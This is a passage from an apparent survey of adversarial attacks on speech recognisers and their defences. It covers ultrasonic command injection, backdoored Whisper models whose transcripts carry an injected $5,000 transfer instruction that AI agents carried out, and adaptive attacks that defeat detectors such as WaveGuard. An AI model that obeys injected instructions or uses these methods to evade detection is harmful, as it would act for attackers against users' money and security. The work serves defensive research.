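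An update that moves the boundary can make new sounds trigger the command as well as stop old ones from working. In the toy example, a sound at (0.4, 1.58) scored −0.02 before the update and 0.019 after it, so it triggers the command only on the new model. An attacker who has kept recordings that narrowly failed can try them again after every update with almost no effort.

An update that helps a voice assistant understand speech in noise may also make some hidden commands more likely to work. Cheng and colleagues mixed 200 ordinary sentences with noise and sent them to five commercial recognisers. Amazon's was fairly robust to the noise, and Google's was the most easily confused. Their ALIF attack also worked much more readily against Amazon than against Google. They suggest that a recogniser that is better at understanding noisy speech may also be better at understanding speech that an attacker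 has deliberately distorted. They present this only as a possibility, and five services are too few to establish it.

An update can also introduce a deliberate weakness. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in openly available speech models. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce the attacker's output when a particular trigger is present and otherwise leaves its behaviour much the same. The trigger was one person's natural voice, so when that person spoke normally, the recogniser wrote down something else. Unlike a hidden command, this attack didn't require anyone to play a sound near the device.

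They first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then trained it on recordings of the target with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Two minutes of real speech from the target were enough when combined with 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. When the target was the actress Judi Dench, OpenAI's Whisper replaced her words with a fixed phrase in an average of 90.2% of clips it hadn't been trained on, and replaced other speakers' words in 1.7%. For four other actors, the average ranged from 50% to 68%.

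In another test, 93.2% of the altered Whisper's transcripts of Dench's speech ended with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed some of the transcripts to AI agents that could operate a simulated bank account, and the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

The attacker needs access to the training process, for example as an employee of the vendor or through a compromised supplier. For Alexa or Siri, getting this access is far harder than buying queries. A smaller company that builds its product on a model someone else fine-tuned is more exposed, because it may never see how that model was trained.

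Ordinary testing could reveal some of these backdoors. Whisper's word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2% on a benchmark of audiobook readings, which the researchers had also used in training. On recordings unrelated to the training, it nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A company that compared the old and new models on varied speech would probably notice the increase, although it might blame a badly executed update.

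The next update may also remove the backdoor by accident, through the same kind of routine retraining that breaks an attacker's recordings, but a vendor can't count on this for every type of model. For two of the targets, Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned the altered Whisper on clean speech that didn't include the target's voice. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 55% and 66% of clips to at most 2.3%. The backdoor was more persistent in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio language model, where one round of clean training lowered the average success rate only from 46% to 32%. For one speaker, only training that included her own voice removed it completely.

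### How to test durability properly

A better experiment would start with recordings all made on the same day and never altered afterwards. These should include songs with the smallest change that works, the same songs with a larger margin, and distorted speech. They should also include clear spoken commands, to show whether the product still works normally, and the original songs, which should never trigger anything.

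About 100 recordings of each kind would be reasonable. If 90 of them survived, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way. That margin applies only if the recordings are independent, so researchers would learn less from 100 versions of ten commands than from 100 different commands.

Researchers should test part of the collection on open recognisers, which they can update themselves. They could fine-tune one copy on noisy speech, retrain another from scratch and replace the feature extraction in a third. Because they would know what had changed, they could connect each failure to a cause. They should try both the old recordings and newly made ones on each updated model. If the old ones fail but the new ones work, the model is still vulnerable.

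Researchers can't see the updates to commercial products, but they can detect many of them by submitting the same set of ordinary but difficult speech clips every day and comparing the transcripts. If the transcripts stay the same for months and then many change overnight, the vendor has probably changed the recogniser, and a hidden command that fails that day has probably failed because of the change. If the transcripts haven't changed, the fact that a hidden command still works is little evidence that it would survive an update.

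The researchers should test every recording weekly, both as a file and through a loudspeaker in a fixed position, with several plays each time. They need the file tests to tell whether a changed recogniser or a worn loudspeaker caused a different result, and the loudspeaker tests to learn much about how the recordings would work in homes. They should keep testing recordings that have failed, since a later update may make them work again.

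Each test also gives the vendor a copy of the recording. A vendor that noticed the same strange clips every week could block them or add them to its training data, and the recordings would then fail sooner than an attacker's. To check for this, the researchers could submit half the recordings weekly and the other half only at the beginning and the end. If more of the weekly recordings failed in the final test, the repeated testing would be a likely cause.

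Whenever a recording stops working, the researchers should try to adapt it into a working replacement within a fixed number of queries. They should report how many queries the replacement took, how much louder it was and whether listeners noticed the command. If the original took 1,500 queries and the replacement takes 200, the update barely inconvenienced the attacker. If the replacement takes 15,000, or works only when everyone in the room can hear the command, the update has removed part of the weakness. The study should run for at least a year, and longer if the ordinary clips show that a vendor has made only one or two changes in that time.

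## Fixes that filter or screen the sound

Ordinary updates sometimes break hidden commands by accident. To stop them deliberately, a vendor can train the recogniser on attacks, but filtering the sound or checking it for signs of tampering is usually cheaper. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone, while altered songs and speech exploit the recogniser, so a fix for one may not stop the other.

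### Why retraining doesn't stop ultrasound

To send a command by ultrasound, an attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with the waveform of a spoken command. If m is the command's waveform and f is the frequency of the tone, the sound that reaches the microphone is

s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft).

All of its energy lies close to f, so people can't hear it. The microphone's output is A · s + B · s², as before. The first term is still ultrasonic, and the low-pass filter removes it. The second term is

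B · s² = (B/2) · (1 + m)² · (1 + cos(4πft)).

The filter also removes the part that oscillates at twice the frequency of the tone. What remains is

(B/2) · (1 + m)² = B/2 + B · m + (B/2) · m².

The constant B/2 carries no sound. The middle term is the spoken command, now at audible frequencies, and the last term adds some distortion.

The recogniser therefore receives something close to ordinary speech and transcribes it correctly. Developers could train it to reject such recordings, but that would only add a detector, and the microphone would still produce the commands.

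Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that an attack's success depended more on the audio hardware than on the recogniser. Success rate and range differed greatly between devices from the same manufacturer that all ran Siri. The recogniser still had some influence, because Siri and Google's voice search gave different ranges on the same iPhone SE. Noise also affected success. In simulated street noise, an Apple Watch 20 centimetres away accepted an ultrasonic "Hey Siri" in 90% of trials but a longer command in only 30%.

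The longest range in those tests was 1.75 metres. A later attack on Alexa and Google Now reached 7.6 metres with an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). The survey also explains that a single powerful loudspeaker can be a poor choice because ultrasonic transmitters have the same kind of imperfection as microphones, and can turn part of the signal into audible sound before it leaves the attacker's equipment.

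### Blocking ultrasound at the microphone

The most direct fix is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues reported that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted their commands well, so this was possible in a consumer product in 2017. They also proposed a circuit for devices with ordinary microphones. It would look for a modulated ultrasonic tone before the low-pass filter, recover the command from it, and subtract that command from the recording. Real speech would be unaffected because it is unrelated to any ultrasound in the room. Both fixes require new hardware, so a software update can't deliver them. The circuit needs the signal from before the filter, which removes the ultrasound in most devices.

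Products released since then still seem vulnerable. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) reproduced three ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks, including the one from 2017. They list all nine test devices, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot, as compatible with all three attacks.

Ning and colleagues' own fix is a small, unpowered 3D-printed cover that fits over the microphone and contains cavities that absorb sound at particular frequencies. A simple cavity absorbs best when its effective depth is a quarter of the sound's wavelength, which is about 3.4 millimetres at 25 kHz. Each cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. Ning and colleagues covered the whole range with three by placing them a tenth of a millimetre apart, so that they affect one another. Side channels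 let ordinary speech through.

In simulation, the cavities let through less than 15% of the ultrasound. If that figure refers to amplitude, the recovered command falls to about 2% of its former amplitude (0.15²), because it scales with the square of the ultrasound's amplitude. To make up the loss, an attacker would need almost seven times the ultrasound amplitude, or 44 times the power. That would mean replacing the 3-watt loudspeaker in these tests with one of about 130 watts, which would be more likely to leak audible sound.

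Ning and colleagues report that the cover stopped every ultrasonic attack they tried within the ranges given in earlier studies, and that the devices still recognised all the ordinary commands, including those of 20 volunteers. The tests took place in a quiet laboratory. The lower limit of 16 kHz matters because one of the three attacks used a tone at 18 kHz, which few adults can hear. A microphone that rejected only frequencies above 20 kHz would still have picked it up.

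A vendor can also filter or screen sound on the device that plays it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) lists proposals to limit the frequencies a device's loudspeaker can produce and to block playback of files with content outside the audible range. These measures would help if an attacker has taken over a phone or computer in the home, but not if the attacker brings their own loudspeaker.

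### Detecting and jamming ultrasound

For devices already in people's homes, a vendor has to rely mainly on software. Recovered commands differ slightly from speech that arrived as audible sound, partly because of the m² term. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on five recordings of each kind and tested it on seven more of each, and it classified all 14 correctly. Detection is therefore possible, but the test was too small to show how reliable it is. A detector that caught only two thirds of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching seven out of seven. The recordings were also all of one phrase, "Hey Siri", in synthetic voices.

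Such a classifier learns from examples of an attack, so it may fail on attacks or microphones that weren't in its training data. Ning and colleagues argue that these detectors often work poorly on new devices because microphones differ in sensitivity and frequency response. They add that smart speakers such as the Echo and HomePod don't give outside developers access to the raw audio. Amazon and Apple don't face this obstacle and could tune a detector to each of their own speaker models.

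Another detector, EarArray, compares the timing of the signal across a device's microphones and needs no information about the command. Many smart speakers already have several microphones, so it may suit them better than cheaper devices with only one.

The defence in *SUAD* transmits ultrasound to disrupt the attacker's. At 50 centimetres, it stopped over 98% of each of three kinds of attack, including commands sent through solid surfaces. The rate stayed above 98% in tests on one phone, with 100 attempts at each of several ultrasonic frequencies. The defender does not have to guess the attacker's frequency, but the protected device needs a nearby ultrasound emitter.

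### Filtering altered audio

Altered songs and distorted speech reach the microphone as audible sound, so blocking ultrasound does not stop them. The simplest defence is to degrade the sound slightly before it reaches the recogniser. The recogniser usually still transcribes ordinary speech correctly, but it often misses the hidden command in an adversarial example that worked only by a small margin on the original sound.

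Downsampling keeps fewer samples per second and then restores the original number by interpolation. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so reducing the rate from 16 kHz to 8 kHz removes everything above 4 kHz. Quantisation rounds each sample to a coarser scale. Six bits allow 64 values, compared with 65,536 in a normal 16-bit recording, so the rounding may erase a small alteration. MP3-style compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, and an attacker would like to hide changes in that same detail.

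Cheng and colleagues tested downsampling and frequency filters on 44 of their distorted ALIF commands, all of which had worked on a commercial transcription service. They submitted the filtered sounds as files.

| Filter | Amazon | Azure | iFLYTEK | Tencent | Still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampled to 12 kHz | 1 of 12 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 38.64% |
| Downsampled to 8 kHz | 3 of 12 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 20.45% |
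| Nothing above 6,000 Hz | 2 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 36.36% |
| Nothing above 4,000 Hz | 1 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 27.27% |
| Nothing below 500 Hz | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 13.64% |

Earlier attacks did worse than ALIF. Cheng and colleagues report that downsampling to 12 kHz stopped every Occam sound and cut NI-Occam's success rate to 30%, and that milder downsampling stopped every TAINT sound. They attribute ALIF's better result to its reliance on speech frequencies, which a vendor can't remove without harming recognition. Yet the most effective filter in the table removed only low frequencies, and even the gentlest stopped more than 60% of the ALIF sounds. Many of these sounds were apparently so close to failing that almost any change stopped them.

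Every ALIF example still worked on Amazon's service after three months in the ageing test, yet Amazon's examples were the easiest to break with filters. They succeeded 8 times in 60 across the five filters, compared with 20 in 50 for Azure. Sounds this fragile would be unlikely to survive a substantial update, so Amazon may have changed its service little that autumn.

Cheng and colleagues give no error rates for ordinary commands passed through the same filters, so we can't tell how many hidden commands failed because the filters disrupted the attack and how many failed because the filters made all speech harder to recognise. A filter that stops 86% of hidden commands isn't useful if it also stops a third of the owner's commands.

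They also write that an attacker could make ALIF more robust by learning which downsampling the vendor uses, but call this a strong assumption. An attacker who searches by querying the vendor's service doesn't need to know the downsampling, or even that a filter exists, if the filter runs in that service. Every transcript then already includes the filter's effect, so the search keeps only sounds that get through. The assumption is stronger for an attack such as NI-Occam, which is built entirely on a local model.

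The cover from *MetaGuardian* also contains a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, where its designers expect most adversarial changes to be. With the cover on, more than 97% of attempts with five published attacks, including ALIF, KENKU and *Devil's Whisper*, failed at 10 centimetres, but some of these sounds would have failed on an uncovered device too. The cover distorts every sound in the same way and its design files are public, so an attacker could include its effect in the optimisation, as others have done with room echoes.

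### Comparing two transcripts

A vendor can use the same filters without letting them degrade what the recogniser hears. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each sound twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation g. They flag the sound as an attack if

D(R(x), R(g(x))) > t.

R is the recogniser, D is the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts, and t is a threshold. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an altered clip as an instruction to open a malicious website. After quantisation, it produced almost exactly the sentence the speaker had said. The two transcripts had little in common, so the detector would flag the clip.

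The method needs no retraining and no knowledge of the attack beyond a few examples for setting the threshold. Hussain and colleagues tested it on 100 clips of ordinary speech and altered versions of them, submitted as files to the open recognisers DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Against attacks that aimed for a particular phrase, five transformations classified between 95% and 100% of clips correctly. These attacks included one designed to withstand simulated room echoes. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 92% against an attack that only garbled the transcript, which can't deliver a chosen command.

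Ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer directly, because the assistant acts on the transcript of the untouched sound. The drawbacks are extra computing and false alarms. The transformations took 0.001 to 0.78 seconds per clip on a processor that needed 2.5 seconds to run DeepSpeech, and the second transcription can run alongside the first. For some attacks, Hussain and colleagues could detect nearly all the altered clips without flagging any of the 100 clean ones. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still flag none of 100 clean clips about 5% of the time. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, that rate would mean about four genuine commands flagged every week. Since attacks are very rare, almost every flag would be a mistake. The vendor could have the assistant ask for confirmation instead of refusing, but that would still annoy customers.

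WaveGuard would probably miss ultrasonic commands, because the microphone turns them into speech clear enough to survive a mild transformation. It would also miss the distorted commands that still work after filtering. With downsampling to 12 kHz as the transformation, 17 of the 44 ALIF sounds would have produced the command in the transcripts from both before and after it, and so passed.

Another detector, MVP-EARS, gives the same sound to several recognisers and flags it when their transcripts disagree. It depends on hidden commands not transferring between recognisers, which is less certain now that attacks have been optimised on several models at once. A different method transcribes the first part of a recording alone and checks the result against the start of the full transcript. Hussain and colleagues report that later researchers defeated this method every time, with very little added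 noise, by including the check in their optimisation.

### When the attacker knows about the filter

That defeat is an example of an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence. It is the main objection to everything in this section that works on altered audio. To get past WaveGuard as well as the recogniser, the attacker adds a term to the sum that Carlini and Wagner minimised:

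minimise A(d) + c₁ · L(x + d, T) + c₂ · L(g(x + d), T).

Now both versions of the sound have to produce the attacker's text, and the detector sees two matching transcripts.

Hussain and colleagues carried out this attack on their own defence with full knowledge of DeepSpeech and the transformation. The next table shows how often the detector was right and how loud the alteration had to be, measured as its peak relative to the peak of the speech. Half the clips were clean, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

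| Transformation | Correct, original attack | Correct, adaptive attack | Loudness of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | −45.3 dB |
| Reducing high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 100% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | −29.4 dB |
| The same, louder attack | – | 50% | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | −29.4 dB |
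| The same, louder attack | – | 50% | −15.1 dB |

The first three transformations worked almost perfectly unless the attacker knew about them, in which case they were useless. The attacker had to add about 1 decibel more distortion to get past the frequency filter.

The last two transformations rebuild the sound from a description of speech. Linear predictive coding describes each short stretch of sound as a simple source, like the vocal cords, passing through a filter, like the throat and mouth. The Mel transformation keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced to roughly match human hearing, discards the phase, and reconstructs a waveform. An alteration has to change speech-like features of the sound to survive either transformation. Defeating the Mel version required an alteration 30 decibels louder (about 30 times the amplitude) than defeating an undefended recogniser.

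*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for systems that identify people by voice. Most of the 22 transformations it tested became ineffective against adaptive attacks, but most of those with a random element still resisted attackers who had only black-box access. Randomness makes the system's responses to an attacker's queries less consistent, so each query gives the attacker less information. It is uncertain whether this would hold for speech recognition, where the attacker wants the system to recognise a particular sentence.

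### Retraining the recogniser to hear like a person

*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger form of filtering, which removes the sounds in a recording that people cannot hear and trains the recogniser to work without them. Some sounds are too faint to hear at their frequency, and a loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. An ordinary recogniser still uses these inaudible sounds, so an attacker can hide a command in them.

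Their filter divides the sound into short frames n and frequencies k. It compares the strength S of each piece with the hearing threshold H at that point, including the effect of masking, and deletes the piece if

S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ.

When Φ is zero, the filter removes only sounds that people can't hear. At larger values, measured in decibels, it also removes faint audible sounds. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

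The researchers then trained the open-source recogniser Kaldi from scratch on 81 hours of filtered speech. Retraining greatly improved accuracy in ordinary use. An unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90%, which rose to 8.74% on speech passed through the hearing filter. The retrained version's rate on filtered speech was 6.10%. With a frequency filter alone, the retrained system did slightly better than the unmodified one, at 5.55%. With Φ at 14 the rate was 7.83%, about one more error in every 50 words than the unmodified system made.

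Eisenhofer and colleagues measured how hard Dompteur was to attack, because it doesn't flag anything and so has no detection rate. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and filters, no limit on loudness, and direct file input, and tried to hide the same short sentence in 50 speech clips. The signal-to-noise ratio here compares the speech with the alteration, so a negative value means the alteration is stronger than the speech.

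| System | Clips with a successful attack | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average. This figure comes from comparing the only two successful attacks at Φ = 12 with the average of 37 sounds from an attack on unmodified Kaldi that hid its changes below the hearing threshold. An average of two attacks is weak evidence. The result for Φ = 9 is more reliable because it is based on 27 successes, with alterations about 13 decibels stronger than in the table's first row. The drop in successful attacks from 50 to 2 is better evidence for the defence than either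 decibel figure.

Setting Φ to zero protects much less. Every attack on speech still succeeded, with an alteration only about 2 decibels stronger. When the researchers used music instead, the attack on the mildest version of Dompteur was quieter than the attack on unmodified Kaldi. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks on music succeeded, and the music was still 16 decibels stronger than the alteration. At Φ = 12, only 3 succeeded, and the alteration was almost as strong as the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the ratio of sound to alteration tends to be higher for music, and that the altered music sounded about as distorted as the altered speech. Still, a vendor worried about commands in songs would need the aggressive settings, which reduce accuracy the most.

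### Is it enough to make the attack audible?

Eisenhofer and colleagues aim to make adversarial examples audible. They do not claim to prevent them, because they assume that a determined attacker can always find one, in the worst case by playing the spoken command. This is a good answer to the objection from adaptive attacks, because an attacker who can beat the defence only by making a louder change loses some of the concealment that a hidden command needs.

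How well Dompteur protects users depends on what people notice. Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 online participants to rate the quality of clean and altered clips, and the participants could clearly tell the sounds made against Dompteur from the originals. But they had the clean version for comparison and knew they were judging sound quality. Someone in a kitchen hears the clip once and might take it for a song on a bad radio. People can also notice noise without hearing a command in it. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their work as a first step towards a recogniser that can be fooled only by sounds in which people would hear the attacker's words.

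Most attacks that work over the air already change the sound audibly. The alterations in NI-Occam's successful sounds were only about 10 decibels weaker than the original audio, yet volunteers rarely recognised the commands. An adaptive attacker could defeat the best version of WaveGuard with a change 15 decibels below the speech. The two figures come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that WaveGuard might not force such an attacker to be any louder than playback over the air already does. The extra 30 decibels are a serious problem for a file that has to sound untouched, but may matter little for a noisy song played across a room.

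A sound that has to survive the room, the filter and a second transcription might also need a larger margin than one that has to survive only the room. Neither team tested this, because both worked only with files and open recognisers. An attacker without access to the model would also have to find the louder sound by trial and error. Hussain and colleagues found that even loud sounds made against an undefended recogniser did not work on a defended one. Adding such a check would therefore probably break many existing recordings at once, and attackers would have to make new ones against the defended product.

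Whether a command is audible matters only if somebody is there to hear it. An attacker who has taken over a loudspeaker and waits until the house is empty can play a louder command, or even ordinary speech, without anyone noticing. Filters and transcript checks offer no protection in that case, because the command is clear and the recogniser would transcribe it correctly.

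## Adversarial training and its price in accuracy

A vendor can also train the recogniser on attacks, which is called adversarial training. Developers make attack sounds against their own model, label each one with the words a person would hear, and train the model to transcribe it correctly. This should stop existing attack recordings from working and make new ones harder to produce. It takes a lot of computing power, and the model often gets worse at transcribing ordinary speech.

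### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average loss L over many recordings x with correct transcripts y. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each recording:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + d, y) ], with d restricted to a set S.

The developers choose S, the set of permitted changes. Usually S contains every change that shifts each sample of the waveform by at most ε.

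This is a min-max problem, and training alternates between its two parts. The program first holds the model fixed and searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and limits each audio sample's total change to ε. The program then holds the altered sounds fixed and adjusts the model to transcribe them correctly. It must search again for the next batch because the adjustment may have made the earlier changes harmless.

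Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use an approximation that shows what this does to the model. For small ε and a limit on each sample,

max L(θ, x + d, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇L‖₁,

where the last term adds up how strongly the loss reacts to each sample of the sound. Training therefore penalises the model for reacting strongly to any small change, which tends to widen the margin around each recording.

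A ten-step search requires ten extra passes through the model for every training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Speech is also harder to protect than images because a recogniser makes a long series of decisions, while an image classifier makes one. Whisper chooses each piece of text from more than 50,000 options, and it has to resist the attack at every choice. Strong attacks are also slow to make. Zheng and colleagues cite about an hour on one graphics card for a single targeted example of the 2018 type. Developers therefore usually train on untargeted attacks, which only have to spoil the transcript.

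### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

The toy model outputs a command when x₁ + x₂ − 2 is above zero, so it gives the harmless sound at (0.9, 1.0) a score of −0.1. If S allows each feature to change by up to 0.1, the worst change raises the score to 0.1 and triggers the command. Adversarial training might prevent this by moving the boundary to x₁ + x₂ = 2.2, so that the same change raises the score only to −0.1. But a softly spoken genuine command at (1.05, 1.05), which used to score 0.1, would then score −0.1, and the assistant would ignore it.

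A more flexible model would not solve this problem, because the point (1.0, 1.0) is a permitted change to both sounds and adversarial training therefore requires two different outputs for the same input. Real speech should seldom cause such a direct conflict, because a change too quiet to notice doesn't turn one sentence into another for a human listener. Quiet consonants are an exception, since a fixed ε may be as large as the consonant itself. Zheng and colleagues suspect a related problem in their own test, because recordings contain many samples close to zero, which a large ε changes a lot. A model may also lack the capacity or the data to learn both ordinary and altered speech well.

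### The test on a small Kaldi model

Zheng and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2021 as a defence against NI-Occam, their own query-free attack. They trained a Kaldi recogniser on Mini LibriSpeech, which has five hours of training speech, using a ten-step untargeted PGD search, and then tested ten NI-Occam sounds, each meant to produce a chosen command. The last column below is an estimate of how often each model would transcribe a plain four-word command perfectly, assuming word errors are independent.

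| Permitted change (ε) | Word error rate | Attack sounds that worked | Plain commands transcribed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.69% | 10 of 10 | 64% |
| 0.002 | 19.82% | 3 of 10 | 41% |
| 0.004 | 31.54% | 1 of 10 | 22% |
| 0.006 | 58.17% | 0 of 10 | 3% |

They write that training failed to converge as ε approached 0.006, so the last row probably describes a model that never converged. They conclude that adversarial training works against their attack, but that losing 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy is unacceptable for a commercial recogniser. Training took about ten days on six graphics cards. If the time grew in proportion to the data, training on 1,000 hours of audio would take more than five years on the same hardware.

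The fall from ten successes to three is only limited evidence of protection. With only ten sounds tested, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Part of the fall may also come from the model's loss of general accuracy. By the estimate in the table, the model trained at 0.002 would get fewer than half of plain four-word commands entirely right, so it would probably miss some disguised ones too.

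The researchers also appear to have made the ten sounds against the original model and then played the same files to the retrained models. This tests whether old recordings still work, but ordinary retraining can break those too. NI-Occam's alterations are also much larger than the changes used in training. On commercial assistants, they averaged about 10 decibels below the original audio. For music with an average amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, that is about 0.03, or 16 times the smallest limit. Adversarial training may have protected the model against larger changes than those used in training, or retraining of any kind may have broken the sounds. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a Kaldi model retrained without attacks, and new NI-Occam sounds made against each defended model.

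### Large recognisers lose less

Recent tests start with a recogniser already trained on a great deal of speech and fine-tune it on attacks, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. Nafez and colleagues used about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic) and four recognisers, including Whisper large-v3-turbo. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested four variants of adversarial training on a smaller model, Whisper-small. The table compares error rates on ordinary speech.

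| Recogniser | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Kaldi model (2021), ε = 0.002 | 10.69% | 19.82% | +85% |
| Whisper-small, English (2026) | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% | +20 to +23% |
| Whisper-small, Chinese characters (2026) | 6.29% | 5.22–5.87% | −7 to −17% |
| Average of four recognisers, three languages (2026) | 16.4% | 20.3% | +24% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo alone, three languages (2026) | 15.7% | 17.5% | +11% |

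Apart from the Chinese result, large recognisers also lose accuracy, but much less. Easier training attacks don't seem to explain the difference. Nafez and colleagues limited each change in proportion to the clip's loudness. For speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, their limit is about 0.002, the same as Zheng and colleagues' lowest setting.

The Chinese models became more accurate, probably because they were trained on more Mandarin speech than the ordinary version, which was apparently trained on only a small development set. This suggests that a vendor can use more data to offset some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, not that adversarial training itself improves accuracy.

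None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. The Kaldi model was small, but it also had only five hours of data and no earlier training. A vendor with far more speech data and computing power might lose less than 11%, but even a small loss matters in a product that people use every day. If Whisper-small's word error rate rose from 4.75% to 5.8%, a household giving 20 four-word commands a day would have about five more failed commands a week, again assuming independent errors.

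A large recogniser can still need adversarial training. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) used a quick one-step attack on the features of undefended recognisers. When the original was 19 decibels stronger than the change, the word error rate rose from 5.60% to 26.74% for Whisper's smallest version, but only from 2.10% to 6.37% for a distilled Whisper large-v3. However, a stronger attack with full access to the model also made the large version produce chosen phrases, in examples where the original was 15 to 31 decibels stronger than the change.

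Adding ordinary training data also helps little, at least when a company fine-tunes a public model. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two recognisers on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. After 1,000 hours, attacks built on the public versions still caused a word error rate of about 82%, only 4 to 5 percentage points lower than after 30 hours. These attacks only had to cause errors, so an update may still break a hidden command, which must produce one exact transcript.

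### Attacks that were not in the training

Adversarial training protects best against the changes in S. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* showed this by making attack files against an ordinary Whisper-small and testing the same files on its adversarially trained versions. The table gives word error rates on English speech, where a higher rate means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained models |
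|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| PGD-style attack with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20–16.98% |
| The same, adjusted to transfer better | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| Change to speech features | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

The first three attacks add a small change to each sample of the waveform, the kind of change the defences address. Even among these three, the version designed to transfer caused about four times as many errors as plain PGD.

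The last attack turns speech into features, alters them, and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. The new waveform can differ from the original by much more than ε at many points but still sound like the same sentence. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of only 5.47%. Adversarial training hardly helped, because S did not contain such changes.

Developers could include feature changes in S, but each addition requires another search during training and may reduce accuracy further. An attacker can then look for a kind of change the developers left out. A larger ε can also reduce accuracy, as the Kaldi model's error rates show.

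Nafez and colleagues instead trained on fewer changes. They assumed an attacker can study the public model but not the company's fine-tuned one. Their method trains on changes that fool the public model and changes that tend to fool both models. It also keeps the fine-tuned model's internal response to an altered sound close to the public model's response to the clean one. Under attacks made on the public model, standard adversarial training cut the average word error rate from 92.6% to 42.8%, and the new method cut it to 27.8%. The new method also did less harm to the recognition of ordinary speech, with an error rate of 18.9% compared with 20.3% for standard adversarial training.

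The protection is weaker against an attacker who uses the same method to train a similar model. In tests with three of the recognisers on Polish and Portuguese, attacks made using such a model raised the average error rate to 43%, compared with 24% for attacks made using the public model. The attacker did not need to query the company's recogniser or have any of its data.

These 2026 tests provide little direct evidence about hidden commands, because none of the attacks was designed to produce a particular phrase. A transcript with 43% of its words wrong may ruin dictation without containing an instruction to unlock a door. Adversarial training might therefore stop more hidden commands than these error rates suggest. But the *Beyond Waveform Robustness* attacks were made without access to the defended models, and an attacker who could optimise against those models would probably do better.

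### A guarantee for very quiet changes

Adversarial training gives no proof that a worse change doesn't exist, because PGD may fail to find it. Randomised smoothing can give such a proof. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a system that adds random noise to many copies of a sound, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer:

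g′(x) = the most common value of g(x + n), with n drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

A small change to x barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the winning answer has a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p at 99%, the limit is about 2.33σ.

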